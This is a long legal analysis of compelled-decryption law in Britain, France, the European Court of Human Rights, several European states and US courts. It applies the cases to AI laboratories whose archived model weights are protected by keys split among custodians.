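To counter the presumption, a defendant who has lost the key needs only to produce enough evidence to make the loss a real issue. The prosecution must then disprove the loss beyond reasonable doubt. A custodian who reported a missing smart card months before the notice, and received a replacement share, should easily produce such evidence for the old card. Someone who says for the first time in court that they have forgotten a passphrase may not have offered enough evidence to raise the issue.

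People who could not reasonably meet the deadline also have a defence if they complied as soon as they could afterwards. This would suit a laboratory that needed a week to restart an offline key service. Destroying a key after receiving the notice would not help, because the duty covers any key the recipient had when the notice arrived or at any time before the deadline.

A notice can also require a recipient who no longer has the key to disclose information that would help the authority find it or decrypt the data. A custodian who had passed a key share to a successor might have to name the successor. In the United States, *Curcio* protects a records custodian from having to give incriminating answers of this kind. British authorities may serve a notice only on someone they believe still has a key, so they can't use one simply to question a person who they know has given theirs up.

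### Secret notices and surrendered keys

A notice may require its recipient, and anyone else who learns of it, to keep it secret. The person who permitted the notice must normally consent to this requirement. The police or another specified agency must also have obtained the encrypted data, or be likely to obtain it, by means that it is reasonable to conceal from somebody to protect an investigation, investigative methods or someone's safety. This condition would be easier to meet for intercepted data than for disks that officers removed from a laboratory in front of its staff.

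Breaking the secrecy requirement carries up to five years in prison. So in an ordinary case, a custodian who obeyed the notice but told a colleague about it could face a longer sentence than one who kept quiet and refused to comply. The Act lets recipients consult a lawyer about the notice. It also provides a defence if software designed to warn of an insecure key revealed the disclosure automatically and the recipient could not reasonably have prevented this. A laboratory that published a live log of every decryption might be able to use that defence, but would have to explain why it hadn't paused the log.

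An authority could in principle use a secret notice to obtain a share of the archive key from an outside custodian without the laboratory finding out. If it did this with three custodians, it would have enough shares to reconstruct the key, and the laboratory might not know.

Section 55 requires ministers, chief constables and the heads of other bodies that use the power to protect the keys they receive. They must store keys securely, limit the number of copies and of people with access, and destroy all records of a key once nobody needs it for decryption. A person who disclosed a key, or whose key or data was involved, can sue if a breach of these duties causes them loss.

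These protections have limits that would worry a laboratory. The authority may use a surrendered key on other data if it could have served a notice for that data as well. If one key unlocks every retired model, surrendering it might therefore expose more than the model that prompted the demand. The duties in section 55 also concern keys and barely cover storage of the plaintext. The code of practice requires officials to handle protected material only so far as is necessary and proportionate, but the Act sets no specific standard of computer security. Damages from a police force would be a poor remedy for the theft of a model that could do serious harm.

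### A locked drawer

The main English ruling on disclosure notices and self-incrimination arose from a terrorism investigation. In 2007 a control order required a man, called H in the judgment, to live in Leicestershire. Prosecutors alleged that S and A had conspired with him to break it. On 9 September S drove H to a new address in Sheffield. Police entered shortly after their arrival and found S alone in a room with a computer, on which someone appeared to have typed part of an encryption key.

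At S's home in London, police recovered deleted documents that led to further charges under terrorism law, but they could not open the encrypted files. They also seized a partly encrypted disc from A's address. They served two notices on S in January 2008 and one on A in March. Both men refused to disclose the keys, and prosecutors charged them under section 53. The men asked the trial judge to halt those charges, arguing that the notices violated their privilege against self-incrimination. He declined, and the Court of Appeal dismissed their appeal in July, giving its reasons on 9 October 2008.

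The judges started from *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that the privilege against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as a blood sample or documents seized under a warrant. They held that an encryption key is such material even when it survives only in someone's memory. The police might have found the key in a shop's records, or seen it on the screen if they had reached the Sheffield room a little later. The judges compared it to the key to a locked drawer, which is neutral whatever the drawer contains.

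Knowledge of the key, unlike the key itself, can be incriminating. If a computer contains illegal images, a person's ability to unlock it helps to show that they knowingly possessed them. The trial judge had treated the key and the knowledge of it as the same thing, and the Court of Appeal disagreed with him on this point. It accepted that a notice may engage the privilege against self-incrimination by making people reveal that they know the key, but only if the data is incriminating.

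The appellants still lost, because in English law the privilege against self-incrimination can give way to a proportionate restriction. The police already had the files lawfully, and decryption would only return them to their original state. The notices required only the keys. At a later trial, the judge could exclude evidence of how the police had gained access, or of the defendant's knowledge of the key, if using it would be unfair. The Court of Appeal thought these safeguards were enough.

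The drawer comparison is the least convincing part of the judgment. In each of the court's examples, the police learn the key from a record or a screen, without the suspect's help. S and A were the only people who knew their keys, and the police needed them to speak or write. A memorised password is more like the safe combination in *Hubbell*. But the English result doesn't depend on the comparison, since the judges assumed that the privilege might apply and upheld the notices anyway. The court did not have to decide whether the offence itself was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, because the appellants had not argued that it was.

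A custodian of archived weights would have an even weaker claim to the privilege against self-incrimination than the defendants in *R v S and A*, because the weights would rarely incriminate the custodian. A British laboratory could claim the privilege itself, because English courts, unlike American ones, have let companies do so since *Triplex Safety Glass v Lancegaye* (1939). But it would have to explain how the weights might incriminate it and why the court should not follow *R v S and A*.

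### Challenging a notice

As late as 2025, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found no detailed case law on how closely courts would examine the reasons for a notice. Its judgment concerned a man it called KNZ, whom London's Metropolitan Police were investigating over an alleged sexual offence on 9 July 2023. He said the encounter was consensual. The police wanted to search his iPhone for messages and other material that might support or undermine the complainant's account.

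The police twice warned KNZ that they might seek a notice, at his interview on 17 July and by email in December. On 1 March 2024 they applied to Southwark Crown Court without him present. A judge gave permission on 3 April, and on 8 April the police served a notice giving him two days to provide his PIN. He complained to the Tribunal the same day and asked it to suspend the notice. The Crown Court judge moved the deadline to 2 July. On 27 June the Tribunal refused to suspend the notice, and on 1 July the judge refused to extend the deadline again. KNZ provided the PIN the next day. The Tribunal heard his case in February 2025 and ruled against him on 11 June.

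The Tribunal compared a disclosure notice to an arrest without a warrant. It asked whether the officer had believed that the statutory conditions were met, and whether that belief was reasonable given what the officer knew at the time. The police cannot later justify a notice on grounds the officer hadn't considered, so the Tribunal disregarded the police lawyer's suggestion that the facts might also indicate fraud. Officers may not demand access merely in the hope of finding something, though they needn't predict exactly what they will find.

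KNZ argued that the notice was neither necessary nor proportionate, that the police could have obtained the information elsewhere, and that they had violated his right to private life. The officer had shown some confusion about whether deception before the meeting could invalidate consent. The Tribunal held that this didn't matter, because the complainant also said he had physically resisted, and the officer had relied on that separately. It considered the planned search proportionate. The police planned to limit the search by keyword and to a period of about three months, and the offence carried a possible life sentence. They had already tried to get material from the dating app.

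A laboratory could benefit from the rule against later justifications, especially if an investigator misunderstood what a weights file could reveal. The timetable would be less favourable, because complaining to the Tribunal did not suspend KNZ's duty to comply, and he gave up the PIN almost a year before he learned the result. The Tribunal had refused to suspend the notice partly because it saw no irreversible harm. It reasoned that the police would handle the data under safeguards, and that if KNZ won, he could ask a criminal court to take that into account. Excluding evidence from a trial would not remedy a leak of a laboratory's weights, so a laboratory would have a stronger case for a suspension. It would first have to persuade the Tribunal that there was a serious legal question to decide.

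### How often authorities use the power

Official figures are patchy. The Chief Surveillance Commissioner (2014) published some of the most detailed, covering the year to March 2014. NTAC approved all 76 applications it received. Investigators decided not to seek a judge's permission in six cases. By the time of the report, judges had granted permission for 37 notices, and police and other agencies had served 33 of them.

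Recipients had complied with seven notices and refused 17, including some carried over from the previous year. Prosecutors charged 11 people but dropped the cases against four. NTAC knew of two convictions so far, one connected with drug imports and the other with indecent images of children. Other investigations concerned terrorism, domestic extremism, fraud, insider dealing, tax evasion and people trafficking.

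On these numbers, of the recipients whose response was known, about 70 per cent refused. The sample is small, and the commissioner complained that investigators were slow to tell NTAC what had happened. Still, refusal is not surprising when the recipient is a suspect, because someone whose phone contains proof of a serious offence may prefer to risk up to two years in prison for withholding the PIN. A laboratory that had done nothing wrong would not have that incentive, and its directors would have little reason to risk a criminal conviction.

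By 2017, applications to NTAC had risen to 108, of which it declined two. IPCO found that a typical notice sought the password to a device that police had seized from a suspect, often in a drugs or child exploitation case. The most recent annual report, IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), counts 363,656 warrants and authorisations across the powers it covers, but its breakdown has no entry for disclosure notices, so it is unclear whether their use has kept growing.

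These figures don't separate companies from individuals, so they don't show whether any company has received a notice. IPCO's 2017 report describes the power as available against "individuals or bodies", but its examples are suspects with locked phones. A company may have complied with a notice without publicity, and if the notice included a secrecy requirement, the company would have committed a crime by revealing it.

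## The French offence of withholding a key and the European Court of Human Rights

France can punish a refusal to decrypt more severely than Britain does in ordinary cases, but the French duty applies to fewer people. It arises only if somebody may have used the encryption in connection with an offence, whereas a British disclosure notice can go to a bystander whose encryption has nothing to do with a crime.

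### Who must give up a key

Article 434-15-2 of the French Criminal Code covers anyone who knows the secret key to an encryption system that may have been used to prepare, facilitate or commit an offence. If that person refuses to give the judicial authorities the key, or to use it for them, the maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €270,000. It rises to five years and €450,000 if complying would have prevented an offence or limited its effects. French law also generally holds companies liable for offences their representatives commit on their behalf, and multiplies the maximum fine by five.

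Parliament adopted the article after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although a bill from that June already contained it. In *Avis de M. Valat, avocat général* (2022), an opinion advising France's highest criminal court, Valat wrote that legislators had apparently been thinking of companies that supply encryption. Those companies also have a separate duty to give authorised state agents their keys within 72 hours. A laboratory that encrypts its own archive isn't such a supplier, but a cloud company that runs the laboratory's key service might be.

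Prosecutors hardly used Article 434-15-2 for years, until several of their offices began charging drug suspects who would not unlock their phones. The link to an offence is easy to show in such cases because the article requires only that the encryption may have been used in an offence. Valat considered proof of actual use unnecessary.

Even this weak requirement would protect most laboratories. Encrypting a retired model to keep thieves out doesn't facilitate a crime, so a prosecutor who merely wanted the weights as evidence would need some reason to think the encryption had helped an offender. The prosecutor would have one if an employee had stolen a model and encrypted the copy, or if executives had hidden incriminating files in the archive.

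### How the French courts confirmed and narrowed the offence

In 2018 a defendant named as Malek B. asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, to strike down the article because it forced suspects to incriminate themselves. The prime minister's representative reportedly suggested interpreting it to exclude suspects. The Council's *Décision n° 2018-696 QPC du 30 mars 2018* instead upheld it without exempting them. The Council reasoned that the article's purpose was to give access to data, not to obtain a confession, and that investigators first had to establish that the suspect knew the key and identify encrypted data that might be connected with an offence. It also reasoned that such data, already stored, existed independently of the suspect's will.

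The Cour de cassation, the highest criminal court, then ruled on what counts as a demand in *Arrêt n°1804 du 13 octobre 2020*. A police officer had asked a man in custody for the codes to three phones. The court held that police officers can make a formal demand under judicial supervision, but that a simple request during an interview isn't one unless the officer warns that refusing may be an offence. If a custodian received no such warning, refusing an informal request for a key share would therefore not be an offence under this provision.

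The French courts took longer to settle whether a phone's passcode is a key. Police in Roubaix arrested a man with an iPhone 4 and an iPhone X, and he refused to unlock them because of intimate photographs. The appeal court in Douai acquitted him of withholding a key, but the Cour de cassation quashed the acquittal in October 2020. A different panel in Douai acquitted him again, reasoning that a passcode merely gives access to a phone's contents, which may or may not be encrypted.

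The full court quashed that acquittal too, on 7 November 2022. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-83.146* (2022) defines a key as any software or other information that makes encrypted data readable, whether the data was encrypted for storage or transmission. A passcode can qualify, but the trial judge must check that the phone uses encryption and that the passcode decrypts at least some of its data.

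This definition clearly covers stored weights. An administrator who knows the password for a hardware module probably knows a "key" in the court's broad sense. It is less certain whether a single key share counts. The 2020 ruling described a key as something that contributes to making data readable, which a share does. The 2022 ruling requires information that makes it possible to read the data, and one share is not enough for that. A custodian who holds only one share could therefore argue in France that it is not a key, whereas the wider British definition leaves little room for that argument.

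### Minteh's four phones

On 17 November 2017 French police stopped Lamin Minteh for driving without a seatbelt. They found a mobile phone, a block of cannabis resin and €6,680 in cash with large traces of cocaine and cannabis on it. At his home they found three more phones, a tablet and another €3,780. Minteh's lawyer declined to attend his interview. When an officer asked for the passcodes, Minteh said he wished to remain silent, and he did not change his mind when the officer warned him that refusing was a further offence. The investigators gave up trying to read the phones.

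In June 2018 a trial court sentenced Minteh to six years in prison, at least four of which he had to serve. The judges said his strategy of silence made them fear he would reoffend on a larger scale. That November the Paris Court of Appeal reduced the sentence to four years. The reduced sentence covered both the drug offences and the refusal, so it doesn't show how much the refusal added.

The appeal judges thought the cash and the resin suggested a connection between the phones and drug dealing. The Cour de cassation accepted this in December 2019, but Valat quotes a criminal law professor, Philippe Conte, who suspected that the judges had really inferred the connection from Minteh's refusal to unlock the phones. If so, the refusal helped establish the duty he was convicted of breaching.

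### Where the independent-existence test came from

Minteh took his case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including France and the United Kingdom. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair trial. It does not mention the privilege against self-incrimination, but the court has long treated that privilege as part of a fair trial.

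The test that decided Minteh's case comes from *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996). Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the drinks company Guinness, had been required by law to answer inspectors' questions about a takeover, and prosecutors used his answers against him at trial. The court found a violation of Article 6. It also set out the exception to the privilege for material that "has an existence independent of the will of the suspect", and English judges later applied that exception in *R v S and A*.

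However, the court had already protected some existing documents. In *Funke v. France* (1993), customs officers suspected a man of having undeclared dealings abroad, and the French courts fined him for not producing his bank statements. In *J.B. v. Switzerland* (2001), the tax authorities fined a man who would not submit papers about his investments. The court found violations in both cases, although any such papers existed whether or not the men wanted them to.

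*De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022) partly reconciled these rulings. A taxpayer had handed over statements from a Luxembourg bank under threat of financial penalties, and the court found no violation. Authorities may compel someone to produce specific documents that they know exist, but may not demand documents that they merely suspect exist. The distinction resembles the American foregone conclusion exception.

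### The decision in Strasbourg

In *Minteh v. France* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights began with the right to remain silent. The judges agreed with the Constitutional Council that the French article is not aimed at obtaining a confession and does not presume guilt. They also relied on its safeguards: a judicial authority must be involved, the suspect must receive a warning, and investigators must show that the suspect knew the key and that the device was used in the offence. The judges overstated the last requirement, since French law requires only that the device may have been used.

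The judges then considered the privilege against self-incrimination, following the steps in *De Legé*. They first asked whether the authorities had coerced Minteh. The French government argued that his detention was the only coercion, but the judges disagreed, because the officer had also threatened him with prosecution for refusing. Minteh also faced criminal charges, so the privilege could apply unless the evidence fell outside it.

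This depended on what counted as the evidence. The campaign group Fair Trials, which intervened in the case, argued that it was the passcode. The judges held that it was the data on the phones, because the police wanted the passcode only to read the data. The English judges in *R v S and A* had said that the key itself existed independently of the suspect's will, but the Strasbourg judges did not have to decide that about the passcode.

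The Court gave two reasons for finding that the data existed independently of Minteh's will. First, the police had already seized the phones, whereas in *Funke* and *J.B.* the authorities lacked the information and could get it only from the person they were coercing. Second, Minteh was no longer the only person who could reach the data, because forensic tools could have retrieved it despite his refusal. The Court considered it irrelevant that the investigators had chosen not to use such tools, or that Minteh had bought the phones and created some of their contents himself. The privilege against self-incrimination therefore did not apply, so the Court did not consider whether the French proceedings had destroyed its essence.

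On 19 May 2026 the seven judges unanimously declared the application inadmissible, dismissing the complaint about self-incrimination as "manifestly ill-founded". This was a decision that the complaint was too weak to proceed to a judgment, although some commentators call it a judgment finding no violation. Unlike a judgment, the decision cannot be referred to the court's Grand Chamber.

Minteh also complained that the French article was too vague and did too little to protect private information. Because he had not raised this complaint in the French courts, the judges rejected it without examining its merits, so somebody else could still bring it.

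### Objections to the reasoning

The legal scholar Javier Escobar Veas, in Verfassungsblog's *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (2026), argues that the judges confused what the police ultimately wanted with what they demanded, which was a passcode that existed only in Minteh's mind. He adds that knowing a passcode can itself be evidence, as the English judges had accepted in *R v S and A*. He asks how forcing someone to reveal a password differs from forcing them to say where they hid a murder weapon, which would clearly engage the privilege against self-incrimination.

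The objection about evidence is strong, but Minteh's case was a poor test of it. He never disclosed the passcodes, and prosecutors did not need his knowledge of them to prove the drug charges. A suspect who disclosed a passcode, and whose knowledge of it then became evidence at trial, would have a better argument that the passcode itself mattered.

Escobar Veas also objects to the role of forensic tools, because nobody proved that any tool could have opened these phones. His more fundamental objection is that if the privilege depends on what investigators can unlock, it shrinks as their tools improve. He doubts that anyone would want suspects to lose the privilege because the state could read their thoughts.

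He proposes asking whether the authorities are forcing defendants to participate actively in building the case against them. This would explain why a password deserves more protection than a fingerprint, but it is hard to apply to cases such as breath tests. A driver who blows into a breathalyser is participating actively, yet *Saunders* puts breath samples outside the privilege.

Fair Trials' *The Right to Silence in the Age of Smartphones*, by the law lecturer Anna Pivaty, proposes a similar test based on whether the suspect has to perform a mental act. Pivaty also points out that the decision barely addresses suspects who claim to have forgotten a password or deny that a device is theirs. If courts expect suspects to prove such claims, the burden of proof shifts to the defence. Even an archive's access logs could not show that a person still remembered a password.

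The judges did not decide whether the proceedings were fair as a whole, because they had already held that the privilege did not cover the data. Pivaty describes the decision as a finding of overall fairness, but it is less flexible than that description suggests. A suspect whose data falls outside the privilege cannot invoke the privilege by pointing to harsh penalties or poor safeguards.

### Ciphertext that no tool can open

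Phones are often easier to open than you would expect from their encryption. A passcode may have only four or six digits, so a phone relies on delays between guesses for security. Forensic companies look for ways around such protections. Valat quotes one of them, Cellebrite, which advertises that it can bypass any pattern, password or PIN lock.

According to French Business Law, French investigators can appoint outside experts, including companies, to recover plaintext or a key. However, no expert could guess the key to a well-encrypted archive. If officers seized the disks, the first of the Strasbourg judges' reasons (possession) would apply, but the second (technical access) would not. The decision doesn't make clear whether both are necessary.

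Some of the ruling's wording suggests that possession is enough. The judges mentioned forensic tools as a further point, and they treated the Constitutional Council as having reached the same solution, although the Council had relied only on the data being fixed on a medium. But they distinguished *Funke* and *J.B.* as cases where the authorities lacked information and could get it only by coercing the person who had it. Police who hold ciphertext they cannot read are in the same position.

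The privilege against self-incrimination probably would not protect the weights. They existed before anyone demanded them, and *De Legé* allows the authorities to compel production of specific existing documents that they know about, which could include a model that a laboratory has publicly promised to preserve. But a suspect who was the only person able to open an archive would have a serious argument that *Minteh* does not decide the case.

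Dividing the key would weaken this argument. If any three of five custodians can open the archive, a suspect with one share is not the only route to the data, because the other four can open it without that share. Many custodians could not raise the argument at all, because the Convention's privilege applies only to people who face criminal proceedings or can expect to, and a custodian whom nobody suspects is a witness.

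### Fingerprints in the Netherlands and Germany

Dutch and German courts have focused on what the suspect has to do. In 2016 Dutch police arrested a man for theft and fraud, and he refused to give them his iPhone passcode. They handcuffed him and placed his thumb on the sensor. The phone was so new that no forensic tool could open it, but the district court still found no breach of the privilege against self-incrimination, because the man only had to endure the measure. The judges said that giving a passcode would have required a statement from him.

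Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Hoge Raad* reports that the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the use of the thumbprint on 9 February 2021. Accounts of Dutch law on passcodes conflict. Pivaty writes that the Supreme Court treats a memorised passcode as protected, but Fair Trials, in its submission in *Minteh*, described Dutch case law as taking the French approach.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in *2 StR 232/24* (2025). During a search, police had pressed a suspect's finger onto the fingerprint sensors of two phones. The court held that this was lawful if access to the data was proportionate and a judge had ordered a search aimed partly at finding phones. It reasoned that the privilege against self-incrimination protects suspects from having to actively help convict themselves, but not from having to tolerate an investigative measure. On that reasoning, police could not force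 a suspect to state a password. A suspected custodian whose smart card opens with a fingerprint may therefore have less protection in Germany than one whose card needs a PIN.

Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, gave forensic tools a different role in *6B_525/2024* (2025). It held that police breach the privilege if they obtain a suspect's phone code without first explaining the suspect's rights. The authorities can then use evidence found indirectly through that breach only if they show that they could have read the phone without the code. This answers part of Escobar Veas's objection, because the state must prove that its tools would have worked, which it could not do for a properly encrypted archive.

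### Whether a European company has the privilege

*Minteh* concerned an individual, and the Strasbourg court does not appear to have decided whether companies also have the privilege against self-incrimination. Companies can rely on other parts of the right to a fair trial, but national laws differ on this privilege. English courts allow companies to claim it, but Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1997 that they cannot, because it rests on human dignity, which a company does not have.

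In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Union's Court of Justice held that the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, may require a company to answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if these help to prove that the company broke the law. The Commission may not require answers that amount to admitting the infringement. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the court declined to apply its rulings on companies to individuals, and gave individuals a broader right to silence in proceedings that could lead to punitive sanctions.

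*Orkem* governs competition investigations and would not directly control a French criminal case. If a court applied the *Orkem* distinction to a laboratory, the laboratory would have to produce its archived weights, because the file already exists. It might still be able to refuse to answer questions such as whether it knew the model was unlawful at the time of release.

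## American rulings on ordering a person to decrypt, 2007 to 2026

Minteh lost in Strasbourg because the data on his phones already existed, but that fact would not have decided his case in an American court. American judges agree that the Fifth Amendment does not protect the contents of files a suspect created voluntarily, but they disagree about what a suspect tells the government by unlocking those files. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

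### The strongbox key and the safe's combination

Courts usually begin with *Doe v. United States* (1988), which did not involve computers. A grand jury wanted Doe's records from foreign banks, and prosecutors asked a court to make him sign a form consenting to their release. (He was not the sole proprietor in *United States v. Doe*, decided in 1984.) The form covered any account he could draw on but didn't acknowledge that he had one. The Supreme Court upheld the order because signing the form would assert nothing about whether accounts existed or who controlled them.

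Justice Stevens, dissenting, made the comparison that the Court later used in *Hubbell*. He thought a suspect might sometimes have to surrender the key to a strongbox but should never have to reveal the combination to a safe, "by word or deed". The majority accepted this distinction in a footnote but thought signing the form was more like surrendering a key.

On this comparison, a custodian's smart card is a strongbox key and its PIN is a combination. The comparison is harder to apply when a court orders someone to type a password without showing it to anyone. In *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (2019), Kerr argues that Stevens's examples don't help with such orders. Telling the police a combination is obviously testimony, but a person who types a password doesn't reveal it. Surrendering a key may or may not be testimony. A man who obeys an order to drop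 a key that officers can see in his hand tells them nothing, but if a subpoena makes him fetch it, he admits that it exists and that he has it.

These are the main rulings on encrypted devices:

| Ruling | Act demanded | What the government had to know already | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boucher*, Vermont magistrate judge (2007) | Supply or enter a laptop password | Nothing would have been enough | Suspect |
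| *Boucher*, Vermont district judge (2009) | Produce an unencrypted copy of the drive | That the files existed, and where | Government |
| *Fricosu*, Colorado federal trial court (2012) | Produce an unencrypted copy of the drive | That files existed and she could reach them, but not what they contained | Government |
| *Doe*, Eleventh Circuit (2012) | Produce the decrypted contents of several drives | Which files were there, and that he could open them | Suspect |
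| *Gelfgatt*, Massachusetts (2014) | Enter passwords for computers and storage devices | That he could decrypt them | Government |
| *Apple MacPro*, Third Circuit (2017) | Produce several devices in unencrypted form | The court left this open, because the evidence met the stricter test | Government |
| *Jones*, Massachusetts (2019) | Enter a phone passcode | That he knew it, beyond reasonable doubt | Government |
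| *Davis*, Pennsylvania (2019) | State a computer password | Nothing would have been enough | Suspect |
| *Andrews*, New Jersey (2020) | State the passcodes for two phones | That the passcodes existed, worked and were known to him | Government |
| *Seo*, Indiana (2020) | Unlock a phone | That she knew the passcode, and that particular files existed and were hers | Suspect |
| *Sneed*, Illinois (2023) | Enter a phone passcode | That the passcode existed, worked and was known to him | Government |
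| *Valdez*, Utah (2023) | State a phone passcode | Nothing would have been enough | Suspect |
| *Payne*, Ninth Circuit (2024) | None: an officer pressed his thumb to the phone | Nothing, because this was not testimony | Government |
| *Brown*, D.C. Circuit (2025) | Unlock a phone with a thumb | The court did not apply the foregone conclusion exception | Suspect |

### Knowing the files or knowing who has the password

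Much of the disagreement concerns what must be a foregone conclusion. Some courts require the government to know what files it will find, while others require it to know only that the suspect can unlock the device.

The early cases concerned files. Sebastien Boucher drove into Vermont from Canada in December 2006 with a laptop. Border officers found it running and saw files whose names suggested child pornography. They arrested him and shut the laptop down, which locked the encrypted part of the drive. In 2007 a magistrate judge refused to enforce a subpoena for the password, which he said existed only in Boucher's mind. Prosecutors then asked for an unencrypted copy of the drive instead, and in 2009 a district judge ordered Boucher to produce one, because officers had already seen some of the files and producing them would tell the government very little.

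Prosecutors in Colorado had charged Ramona Fricosu with mortgage fraud. Nobody had seen the files on the laptop at issue, but she had talked about it in a recorded call with her former husband, who was in prison. The judge found it more likely than not that the laptop was hers or that she could open it, and ordered her to produce the contents.

A month later the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, required more of the government. Investigators believed that a man, also called Doe in the judgment, had child pornography on hard drives encrypted with TrueCrypt. Their examiner could open parts of the drives, which were blank, but couldn't say whether the locked parts contained anything. The court held that Doe could refuse to decrypt the drives. The exception applied only if the government could show with "reasonable particularity" that it already knew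 of the files, and it did not know whether there were any.

Kerr thinks the Eleventh Circuit confused unlocking a container with searching it. A suspect ordered to find and hand over certain documents reveals which ones he thinks fit the description, so it matters how well the government has described them. If he only has to unlock the drive, the police do the searching. Kerr suggests the result might still be defensible on one reading, because TrueCrypt lets users hide one encrypted area inside another, and an order to produce everything in decrypted form could have forced Doe to reveal a hidden area that the government didn't know about.

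Massachusetts took the other approach. Leon Gelfgatt, a lawyer accused of mortgage fraud, had told the police that he could decrypt his computers, and in 2014 the state's highest court held that he could be compelled to do so. In *Jones*, a sex trafficking case involving a phone, the same court required proof beyond reasonable doubt that the suspect knew the passcode. A federal judge in California had required only "clear and convincing" evidence in *United States v. Spencer* (2018), and the *Fricosu* judge had required only that the fact be more likely than not. Kerr found almost no precedent on which standard to apply. In *Sneed*, a case about cheques, Illinois joined the states that focus on the passcode.

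Katelin Seo won in the Indiana Supreme Court because the state had shown only that she knew the passcode to her iPhone. A detective who suspected her of harassing a man wanted her to unlock the phone, and a judge held her in contempt for refusing. The Supreme Court reasoned that unlocking it would also tell the state that there were files on the phone and that she possessed them.

The choice of test would matter most if investigators suspected an engineer of copying a retired model and found an encrypted drive at the engineer's home. Under the Massachusetts test, proof that the engineer regularly unlocked the drive might be enough to justify an order to decrypt it. Under the Eleventh Circuit's test, investigators would also need to know that the drive held the weights or other files they could describe.

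### Saying a passcode and typing it

In several states, it also matters whether the government demands the passcode itself. Joseph Davis, a Pennsylvania man suspected of sharing child pornography, told officers that his computer's password had 64 characters but refused to give it to them. The state's Supreme Court held that stating a password is testimony and that the foregone conclusion exception can never apply to it. The following year, New Jersey's Supreme Court disagreed and ordered Robert Andrews, a former sheriff's officer accused of helping a drug suspect, to disclose the passcodes for his two iPhones.

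*State v. Valdez* (Petersen, 2023) gives the fullest explanation of the Pennsylvania view. Police in Utah had arrested Alfonso Valdez for kidnapping and assaulting his former girlfriend. They had a warrant for his phone but couldn't get past its pattern lock. A detective asked Valdez for the pattern and warned that police would otherwise use a laboratory procedure that would destroy the phone. Valdez told him to destroy it. At the trial, prosecutors told the jury about this refusal and used it to cast doubt on a defence witness who said she had seen friendly messages between the couple. The jury convicted Valdez, but an appeal court reversed the conviction.

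Utah asked its Supreme Court to restore the conviction, arguing that a passcode has no meaning of its own and that providing it would have been like Valdez opening a door to officers with a warrant. Justice Petersen, writing for the court, accepted that there may be little practical difference between telling police a passcode and handing them an unlocked phone. But the court reasoned that the act-of-production doctrine, with its foregone conclusion exception, is for working out what a person implies by an act. Someone who states a passcode is directly telling police what they know. That is ordinary testimony, which the government can't compel from a suspect merely because it already knows the answer.

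The court did not decide whether Utah could have ordered Valdez to unlock the phone himself. Prosecutors can therefore often avoid the problem by asking for an act, such as logging in, rather than a statement.

### Fingerprints and the choice of finger

Federal appeals courts disagree about forced fingerprint unlocking, although the facts of their cases also differed. In California, officers searching a parolee, Jeremy Payne, took hold of his thumb and used it to unlock his phone. According to Reason, the Ninth Circuit held that this required "no cognitive exertion" and was like taking blood or fingerprints at a police station.

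In *United States v. Brown* (2025), the D.C. Circuit considered the case of Peter Schwartz, whom a jury had convicted of assaulting police at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. An FBI agent had ordered him to unlock his phone, and he had done so with his thumb. The judges held that by doing so he had told the agent that he controlled the phone, knew how to unlock it and knew which finger worked. They compared this to a lie detector test, in which the body's response reveals a thought, and contrasted it with a blood sample, which means nothing until a laboratory has analysed it.

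The judges considered their ruling consistent with *Payne*, because the Ninth Circuit had said it might have ruled differently if the officer had made Payne choose the finger. On that view, oddly, a suspected custodian whose smart card has a fingerprint reader has more protection if an officer orders them to unlock it than if the officer grabs their hand, because the privilege covers communication rather than force.

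The government also lost the evidence from Schwartz's phone, including messages it had used to get a second warrant. It argued that it would have opened the phone anyway, and it had later done so with a variation on a password Schwartz had supplied. But it could not prove that he had supplied the password voluntarily. The court ruled on 17 January 2025. President Trump pardoned the Capitol defendants, including Schwartz, three days later (Sulkowski, 2025, *DC Circ. Cellphone Ruling Upends Law Enforcement Protocol*).

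The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Compelled Decryption Primer* (2025) lists a New York appeals court among those that have since treated unlocking by fingerprint or face as testimony. It also reports that federal trial judges in New York City have disagreed about passwords. A Manhattan judge applied the foregone conclusion exception in December 2023, and a Brooklyn judge refused to in March 2025.

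### The Supreme Court's silence

Andrews asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, but it declined. Commentators had hoped it would use the case to clarify the law, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2021). *Valdez* then looked like a better opportunity. Kerr wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that the Utah and Pennsylvania courts disagreed with New Jersey's on whether suspects can be made to disclose passwords. He also thought *Valdez* was better suited procedurally because it came after a trial, while most disputes about unlocking reach the appeal courts before one.

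The Utah Attorney General's *UT v. Valdez Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether disclosing a passcode is testimony and whether the foregone conclusion exception applies. Seventeen other states supported Utah in the Indiana Attorney General's *Brief of Indiana and 16 Other States as Amici Curiae* (2024). The Court did not rule on those questions, and as of December 2026 it appears not to have decided any compelled decryption case.

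In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on cellphone location history. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court rules constitutional privacy protections apply to cellphone users' location history* (2026) describes the case of a bank robber whom police identified with a geofence warrant, which demands data on every phone near a place at a given time. The ruling concerned the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, so it doesn't settle what a suspect can be made to say or do.

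### Kerr's rule and its critics

Under Kerr's proposed rule, a suspect has no privilege to refuse an order to enter a password if the government puts the device in front of the suspect at the password prompt and has independent evidence that the suspect knows the password.

Kerr reasons that by entering a password a person asserts only "I know the password". He knows the passcode to his sister's phone but not what files are on it, so by unlocking it he would admit only that he knows the passcode. If the government can already prove that, it gains nothing from his admission. Under his approach, if police find one encrypted computer in a house with three residents and can't tell who uses it, each resident can refuse to enter the password, because whoever enters it would supply the missing evidence. Kerr would also bar prosecutors from telling a jury about an admission that they had claimed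 not to need. Oregon's Supreme Court imposed a similar limit in *State v. Pittman*.

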